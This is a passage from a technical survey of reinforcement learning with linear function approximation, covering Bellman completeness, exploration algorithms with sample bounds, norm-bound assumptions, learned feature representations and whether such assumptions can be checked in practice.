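However, each regression also requires |φ(s,a)ᵀθ| to stay below a limit at every state-action pair. To check this, the algorithm must find the largest value of φ(s,a)ᵀθ over all pairs, including those in states the learner has never visited. Wu and colleagues assume an oracle that does this. The limit can be exponentially large without slowing the method down much, because the running time depends on the limit only through its logarithm. The algorithm also needs an experimental design for the whole feature set before it starts. In a game like Tetris, both the oracle and the design would take work to obtain.

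Wu and colleagues extend the regret bound to positive inherent Bellman error ℐ. This adds about d^(3/2)H^(3/2)√ℐ per episode to the bound, plus a term that is large when some features are nearly parallel. With d = 20 and H = 10, the square-root term alone exceeds 10, the largest possible loss per episode, once ℐ is above roughly 10⁻⁵.

The definition behind this result also covers less than it seems to, because it allows weights of any length. If the expected next value for some weight vector is 0.01 away from the nearest linear function, then it is 10 away for weights a thousand times as long. A finite bound on the error can therefore hold for all weights only if the error in the transitions is zero, so the only new case is misspecified rewards. Limiting the length of the weights would fix the definition, but the algorithm's own weights can be exponentially large, so it is not clear that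 the proof would still work.

### Finding the feature directions step by step

In 2026, Mhammedi and colleagues removed the need for the oracle over the feature space. Their algorithm is also for deterministic transitions with random rewards and starting states. It only has to find the action with the largest φ(s,a)ᵀθ in a given state, which it can do by trying every action if there are finitely many.

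The algorithm first explores one step at a time. For step h it builds a subspace Sₕ of known feature directions and a set Ψₕ of policies that reach them, both empty at the start:

1. Choose a direction θ orthogonal to Sₕ. Use φₕᵀθ as the only reward, plan with the data from earlier steps, and do the same for −φₕᵀθ.
2. Play both policies many times and count how often their features at step h fall outside Sₕ.
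3. If one of them leaves Sₕ often enough, add it to Ψₕ, add a new direction to Sₕ, and start again.
4. If neither does, try the next direction. Stop when every direction orthogonal to Sₕ has failed the test.

Each round adds a dimension, so Sₕ can grow at most d times. In the walk on a line, the reward φ₁ leads to the policy that always moves right and the reward φ₂ to the one that always moves left. Two policies per step are enough for any number of states.

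Planning is noiseless because the transitions are deterministic and the algorithm chose the rewards itself. From nearly every starting state, the policy the algorithm finds gets as far in direction θ as any policy can. If this policy rarely leaves Sₕ, no other policy leaves it much more often, and the algorithm can safely stop. It identifies the relevant directions exactly, so there are no small gaps at one step that could grow at the next.

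Because starting states are random, the algorithm must pick a new direction that later episodes will also cover. Among n+1 independent random vectors in d dimensions, at most d can lie outside the span of the others. By symmetry, the last one lies outside the span of the first n with probability at most d/(n+1). With d = 20 and n = 1,999, this bound is 1%.

Noisy rewards require a second set of policies. Policies whose average features span all directions are enough when the data contain no noise, but they can amplify errors when the data are noisy. For example, average features of (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) span the plane, but (0, 1) is 1,000 times their difference, so an error of 0.001 in each policy's average reward can become an error of 2. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore also compute d policies at each step, called a barycentric spanner. The average features of any policy are, up to a small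 error, a combination of theirs with coefficients between −2 and 2. With d = 20, errors of 0.001 then contribute at most 0.04.

The last stage estimates the reward weights at each step by ridge regression on data from the spanner. It then plans with the policies in the sets Ψₕ, treating the estimated rewards as exact. Noise therefore affects only the estimates of immediate rewards, and the regressions that carry values back one step remain exact.

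The sample complexity and running time are polynomial, but the sample bound is far too large to be practical. For d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, a single test in step 2 takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes, even with unspecified constants and logarithms set to 1. The theorem also assumes exact completeness, and the exact regressions it depends on would have to change if ℐ were positive.

### The dispute over norm bounds

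FRANCIS and the algorithm of Golowich and Moitra both assume that Q-functions have weight vectors of limited length. The latter requires any linear function with values between −1 and 1 to have weights of length at most B, where B is polynomial in d. Bounded values don't guarantee this, because if the features are short, the weights must be long to produce values of ordinary size.

Wu and colleagues give an example with three states and a single action. With probability 1−p, the first state leads to a state with reward 1, and otherwise it leads to one with almost no reward. Its transitions are linear in a two-dimensional feature vector of length √p. The paper prints the length as p, but the argument still holds. For small p, the first state has a value of nearly 1, so the weights need a length of almost 1/√p, which is 100 for p = 0.0001 and grows without bound as p shrinks. The example factorises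 like a linear MDP but violates the limit that Jin and colleagues place on μₕ, so LSVI-UCB's guarantee doesn't cover it either.

Some work on learners that combine a fixed dataset with online interaction makes the stricter assumption that a Bellman backup never increases the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This can fail even in tabular problems. Suppose 100 states lead to one final state with reward 1, and each state has its own feature. Representing the final state's value takes a single weight of 1, while representing its backup takes 100 weights of 1, so the length grows from 1 to 10.

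Rescaling can fix the three-state example. Multiplying all feature vectors at a step by an invertible matrix changes the lengths of the weights but not the set of linear functions, so completeness is unaffected. A theorem of Fritz John from 1948 implies that some matrix always brings B down to √d while keeping every feature vector no longer than 1. So in principle, the bound of Golowich and Moitra covers every complete MDP with bounded features. But finding the matrix generally requires knowing the features of all state-action pairs, and an online learner doesn't know them. Wu and colleagues also doubt that a good normalisation is easy to find.

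So the bound B matters when the features are badly scaled and the learner cannot correct them. A large B can greatly increase the sample bound of Golowich and Moitra, where B has an exponent of order A. Mhammedi and colleagues limit only the immediate-reward weights, to a length of √d, because noiseless regressions can recover value weights of any length.

### Random transitions with many actions

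The table uses d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 0.5, with ten actions where the number of actions matters, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Transitions | Main restriction | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELEANOR | Random | No known polynomial-time implementation | 1.6 × 10⁷ |
| FRANCIS | Random | Policies reach every feature direction | 3.2 × 10⁹ |
| Golowich and Moitra | Random | Few actions, bounded weights | About 10³⁶, if the exponent is A |
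| Wu and colleagues | Deterministic | Oracle over the whole feature space | 6.4 × 10⁸ |
| Mhammedi and colleagues | Deterministic | Bounded reward weights | More than 3 × 10¹⁶ |

None of the polynomial-time methods covers random transitions when there are many actions and some directions are hard to reach. Randomness makes the regression targets noisy, so estimates are no longer exact inside the span of the data, as the arguments for deterministic transitions require. Proofs for low-rank MDPs avoid a similar problem by redirecting rarely visited states to a terminal state, which barely changes the value of any policy, but the altered MDP may no longer satisfy linear Bellman completeness.

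A similar gap exists under the related assumption that Q^π is linear for every policy. Ke and colleagues closed it only for deterministic transitions. For random transitions, the classification routine in *Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions* (2025) is known to be fast only when d is constant.

*Frozen Policy Iteration for MDPs with Stochastic Transitions under Linear Qπ Realizability* (Xia, Qiu and Tong, 2026) takes another approach and gives the learner a reference policy. Its algorithm works backward from the last step, freezing the policy for one whole step at a time, and follows the reference policy through the earlier steps. It needs about d²H⁷C∗/ε³ episodes, where C∗ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the best policy's probability of visiting the pair to the reference policy's. If the reference policy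 chooses actions uniformly at random, the only guarantee is that C∗ is at most Aᴴ, which is about a million for four actions and ten steps.

Under linear Bellman completeness, a learner given a good reference policy could solve the problem by collecting a dataset with that policy and running the polynomial-time actor-critic method for fixed datasets, provided the weights are bounded. No known algorithm can efficiently find such data from scratch.

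As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a polynomial-time algorithm for the general case, or a proof that none exists, since the work of Mhammedi and colleagues. The hardness results for linear Q∗ do not rule out such an algorithm, because the MDPs they use need not satisfy linear Bellman completeness. A hardness proof under completeness would have to show that exploration itself is computationally hard, because planning is easy once the learner has well-spread data.

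## 2020 to 2026: learned features and whether the assumptions hold in practice

Every algorithm so far receives φ as an input. In practice, a learner usually starts from raw observations such as images or joint angles, and *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) notes that nobody knows good features for these in advance. Researchers have therefore tried to learn φ from data. Their experiments provide most of the evidence on how close realistic tasks come to satisfying the assumptions.

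### Fitting a factorised model

In a low-rank MDP the transition probabilities factorise as in a linear MDP, but the learner does not know φ. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) gives the learner a list of candidates for φ and another for μ, and assumes that the true functions are on the lists.

Low rank alone would not be enough to make learning sample-efficient. Suppose there are M starting states, and in each of them one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one. The transition matrix has rank 2, with features (1, 0) for the good action and (0, 1) for the bad one. These features identify the good action in every state, but a learner that doesn't know them and has seen only half of the starting states must guess in the rest. The sample bound therefore has to depend on the set of candidate feature maps, and it grows with the logarithm of their number. If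 all 2ᴹ possible maps are candidates, this logarithm contributes a factor of M.

FLAMBE repeats three steps:

1. Collect transitions at each step h by following an exploration policy up to h and then taking a random action.
2. Fit φ and μ by maximum likelihood, choosing the candidates that maximise Σ log(φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′)) over all transitions so far.
3. Plan inside the fitted model. Find the policy with the largest average φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ sums the feature covariances of the policies found so far, and repeat until no policy exceeds a threshold. A mixture of these policies explores in the next round.

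The algorithm takes a random action in step 1 because the fitted features can be wrong even when the fitted probabilities are right. It cannot rely on those features to choose the last action before a measurement, so the bound depends on the number of actions, A.

The result is a model whose next-state distributions are within ε of the true ones in total variation, on average along any policy. FLAMBE ignores rewards while it explores, so the model works for any reward function chosen later. The number of episodes is of order

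d⁷H²²A⁹/ε¹⁰,

times the logarithm of the number of candidates. For d = 20, H = 10, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10⁴³. The running time is polynomial only if the learner has two oracles, one that solves the maximum-likelihood problem and one that draws next states from any candidate model.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) report in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* that a 2021 algorithm by Uehara and co-authors replaced FLAMBE's covering policies with an exploration bonus. Zhang and colleagues' variant, CTRL-UCB, refits the features after each new transition, adds a bonus like LSVI-UCB's to the reward and plans in the fitted model. In discounted MDPs it needs about d⁴A²/((1−γ)⁵ε²) samples, which is 6.4 × 10¹² for d = 20, A = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. This figure is not strictly comparable with FLAMBE's because ε here measures lost value rather than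 model error.

Both FLAMBE and Uehara's algorithm rely on the maximum-likelihood oracle, which is hard to build. Probabilities must sum to 1 at every state-action pair, and with images as states nobody can compute the sum. CTRL-UCB avoids this with a contrastive loss. It writes the transition probability as p(s′)·φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′) for a fixed distribution p, draws decoy states s̃ⱼ from p, and trains φ and μ to pick out the true next state by maximising the average of

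log [ φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′) / ( φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s′) + Σⱼ φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s̃ⱼ) ) ].

Any normalising constant cancels in the ratio. As the number of decoys grows, the solution approaches the maximum-likelihood solution. The sample bound holds only in the limit of infinitely many decoys.

### Features that predict their own next value

Bellman completeness does not require a model that predicts every detail of the next state. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Bellman Complete Representations for Offline Policy Evaluation*, learn complete features for evaluating one policy π from a fixed dataset. They look for a φ with a matrix M and a vector ρ such that

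Mφ(s,a) = γE[φ(s′,π(s′))] and ρᵀφ(s,a) = r(s,a).

If these hold, the backup of φᵀw under π is φᵀ(ρ + Mᵀw), so it is linear for every w. The converse is also true if the data cover all feature directions. The search over worst-case weights in the definition of inherent Bellman error therefore reduces to a regression, and for deterministic transitions the loss is

L(φ) = min over M, ρ of mean[ ‖Mφ(s,a) − γφ(s′,π(s′))‖² + (ρᵀφ(s,a) − r)² ] − λ log det( mean[φφᵀ] ).

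In the two-state example from 1996, the feature (1, 2) would require M to be 2γ in x₁ and γ in x₂. The best single value is 1.2γ, which is also the factor by which value iteration multiplied the weight, and it leaves a mean squared error of 0.4γ². With a feature equal to 2 in both states, M = γ fits exactly.

The log-determinant term rewards features that spread the data over all directions. Without it, φ could shrink towards zero, since features that are all zero can be predicted with no error.

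When transitions are random, the squared error must be corrected because it includes noise that no predictor can remove. If the next feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, its mean is 0 and M = 0 is exactly right, but the squared error is still γ². Chang and colleagues subtract the lowest squared error that a flexible second function can achieve, which here is also γ², so the corrected error is 0.

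Their guarantee requires only one candidate φ that is complete and well covered, whereas the usual analysis of repeated regression with neural networks requires the whole class of networks to be closed under backups.

They tested the method on four image-based control tasks, running repeated linear regression on the learned features with 100,000 transitions from a policy that scored about a quarter as well as the one being evaluated. On some tasks, the error grew exponentially with the number of rounds when they used features from two popular methods, CURL and SPR. It never did with the new features. Both older methods still failed after they added 100,000 transitions from the policy being evaluated, so poor coverage was not the only cause. The estimates got worse on one task without the completeness part of the loss, and on another without the log-determinant.

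Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing completeness because it varies completeness directly, but it doesn't show that the learned features are complete. The learned features did about as well as repeated regression with a full neural network from the usual starting states, and did better only when the evaluation included later states.

### Regression on ordinary network features

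In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested features that were not trained for completeness. They trained networks on six standard control tasks and took the last hidden layer as φ. Since the network's output is linear in that layer, these features can represent the final policy's values about as well as the network can. The researchers then evaluated that policy using a million of its own transitions plus varying amounts of other data.

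The table lists root-mean-square errors for LSTD, which solves for the weights in one step. The average true values are 321 in Hopper and 337 in Walker2d.

| Random-policy data added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

More data made the estimates worse. Repeated regression was even less stable. With a million transitions from a weaker policy added, its error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of 24 cases and exceeded the difference in value between the two policies in 19. These figures are favourable because Wang and colleagues chose the regularisation constant that turned out best.

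Ignoring regularisation, each round of repeated regression multiplies the error in the weights by Mᵀ, where M is the matrix from Chang and colleagues' loss after it is fitted to the data. If M has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, the error grows exponentially, as in the theory of fixed datasets. The experiment measures this growth and doesn't test completeness directly. But in these runs at least a third of the data came from the target policy, and the features could represent that policy's values, so a lack of completeness is the most likely explanation.

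### Linear values on contrastive features

Zhang and colleagues ran CTRL-UCB on simulated robots for 200,000 steps, once with a linear Q-function on the learned features and once with a small network on top of them. This comparison bears on the linear MDP assumption because the linear version should be enough if the assumption holds. The scores for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep method, come from an earlier benchmark.

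| Task | Linear Q-function | Network on the features | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,667 | 4,889 | 4,001 |
| Ant | 3,033 | 1,807 | 2,013 |
| Walker | 1,671 | 3,241 | 2,216 |
| Hopper | 775 | 2,911 | 1,816 |
| Humanoid | 1,166 | 1,606 | 1,794 |

The linear version did much better on Ant and much worse on Hopper and Walker. The losses don't refute the assumption, because the learner also adds a bonus and a reward for randomness to the values, and neither is linear in φ. The scores are also noisy because there were only four random seeds. Still, they show that the features are useful, particularly when rewards are rare. On a sparse-reward walking task, the version with a network scored 697, against 312 for SAC.

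These all measure final performance. The only direct check of the transition model was a plot from a small maze, in which the learned probabilities were centred on the correct next position.

In *Efficient, Low-Regret, Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, John, Maniu and colleagues (2024) ran LSVI-UCB itself and two variants that save memory by discarding data. One variant restarts from scratch every K^c episodes, where K is the total number of episodes. Its memory grows as K^c instead of K, and its regret as K^(1−c/2) instead of √K. On random linear MDPs with 500 states and 30 features, both variants had almost the same regret as the original.

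The researchers also used Zhang and colleagues' contrastive method to fit 512 features to each of two Atari games, Alien and Phoenix, and then ran the algorithms in the fitted linear models. These models are linear by construction, so the experiment cannot test whether the games themselves are linear. After 280 episodes of Alien, LSVI-UCB had used 2.4 GiB of memory and taken 1.7 hours. The variant with regular restarts had used 1.3 GiB, and the variant that updates its policy only when the data matrix has changed enough had taken 0.3 hours.

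The three algorithms earned nearly identical total rewards, but this is weak evidence that they learn equally well, because the totals don't show that any of them improved. On Alien, all three averaged about 99.3 per episode over the first 100 episodes, and the average was still 99.3 at the end of the runs. The size of the bonus may explain the flat average. With 512 features, the theoretical bonus keeps estimates at the cap until a direction has roughly 512², or 262,000, effective samples, and the longest run had 500 episodes. The regret bound is vacuous here until about 3 × 10¹¹ episodes.

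### Deep methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods use linearity as a training signal and then use a network to correct for its failures. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) start from a loss much like that of Chang and colleagues, without the log-determinant, that trains an embedding z of each state-action pair so that the reward and the next pair's embedding are linear in z. They prove that the error of the resulting linear value function is at most 1/(1−γ) (100 for γ = 0.99) times a combination of the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next embedding.

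Their practical algorithm, MR.Q, departs from this in two ways. The embedding of the next state-action pair depends on the current policy, which keeps changing, so MR.Q predicts an embedding of the next state alone. It also computes that target embedding with an older copy of the network to stop the embeddings from collapsing. The full loss, which *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) restates, sums the errors over several future steps and includes a term for predicting whether the episode has ended. After these changes, the value function is no longer guaranteed to be linear in z, and MR.Q feeds z into a non-linear network.

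MR.Q was competitive with specialised methods across 118 environments using a single set of hyperparameters, which is strong evidence that its training signal is useful. The result doesn't show that the features satisfy either assumption, because the value function is non-linear.

Spectral methods stay closer to the linear MDP by factorising the transition probabilities. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers contrastive, variational and score-matching ways of fitting the factors, and tests the resulting learners on benchmark tasks. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) points out that rewards pose no extra difficulty, since the learner can append the reward to φ as one more feature.

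Nabati, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Bellman Method*, seek features with low inherent Bellman error for the usual backup, which takes a maximum over actions. Minimising ℐ directly is hard because each choice of features requires finding the weights whose backup has the largest error under its best linear fit. They instead consider a matrix of backed-up values, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each weight vector. If ℐ = 0, every column is linear in φ, so the matrix has rank at most d. The method alternates between updating φ and updating the weights of the backups, much as power iteration finds leading singular vectors.

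It also explores by adding Gaussian noise to the weights, with more noise in poorly covered directions. Nabati and colleagues report better scores on Atari games, including some that are hard to explore. These scores also measure final performance rather than ℐ. Their loss is an average over sampled weights and states, while ℐ is a worst-case error, so even a small loss would not bound ℐ.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

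Steier calls Bellman completeness "rarely checkable in practice" and warns that applying linear-MDP bounds to arbitrary deep features can create false confidence. The linear MDP assumption is no easier to verify. Zhang and colleagues observe that the limit on the size of μ involves an integral over all states for every bounded function, which nobody can compute for a neural network. John and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hwang and Oh that one cannot tell from a feature map alone whether a linear MDP can be built on it.

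Steier proposes testing features by fitting value functions with ridge regression on data from a random policy and checking whether the Bellman errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. If they do, the features are inadequate. Features that pass may still be inadequate, because the test covers only the value functions that were fitted and the states a random policy reaches.

Exact linearity with few features is also rare, as the linear-quadratic regulator showed. A linear approximation has to be very accurate for the bounds to apply. With the 512 features and 50 steps of the Atari experiment, the guarantee for a ζ-approximately linear MDP is vacuous once ζ exceeds about 0.00004.

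The best defense of the assumptions is that they explain which features help. Ordinary regression theory does not explain why estimation can fail even when the features can represent a policy's values, or why adding a feature can do harm. Completeness explains both, and it suggests training features to predict their own values at the next step. The results of Chang and colleagues and of MR.Q support this advice, but they do not justify quoting a regret bound for a deep network, because none of these experiments measured ζ or ℐ for the learned features.

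### When the problem supplies the features

In some problems the user can choose good features by hand. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, study problems where the learner's actions cannot influence any of the randomness. In one example, about storage, the state is the stored amount and the current market price. The learner knows how buying and selling change the stock and the reward, so it only has to learn how prices move. It can work out from a single record of prices what any policy would have earned, so it doesn't need to explore deliberately.

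For each price, the value after a trade depends only on the stored amount. Liang and colleagues approximate this value by interpolating between fixed levels called anchors. If there are anchors at 2 and 3, a stored amount of 2.3 has a feature of 0.7 for anchor 2, 0.3 for anchor 3, and zero for every other anchor.

Their algorithm, LSVI-PE, estimates the price transitions from counts. It then works backwards, computing the average value of the best next trade at every anchor and price, and acts greedily. With N anchors, X possible prices and an inherent Bellman error of ε, its regret is

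Õ( (H + √N)·XH√K + HεK ).

For 20 anchors, 5 prices and H = 10, the first term is about 724√K, compared with 2,000√K for ELEANOR with 20 features. The approximation term has no √d factor because this kind of interpolation is an averager, a type of function approximator from the 1990s, and cannot increase the maximum error.

The user can also judge the approximation from the problem itself. If the value changes by at most 1 per unit of stock, anchors 0.1 apart give an interpolation error of at most 0.05.

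Liang and colleagues also prove bounds without the ε term, but these require that one step under any policy transform the features by a matrix that never lengthens a vector. This example violates that condition because a policy that sells everything takes two different anchors to the same empty stock, and a matrix that does this must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least √2. The bound with the ε term does not need the condition.

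In Liang and colleagues' storage simulations, the greedy method beat a version with optimistic bonuses at all three horizons tested. The result depends on knowing the rewards and the effects of actions. They prove that if either is unknown, every purely greedy learner has regret proportional to K in some MDP. The model also excludes traders large enough to move the market price.
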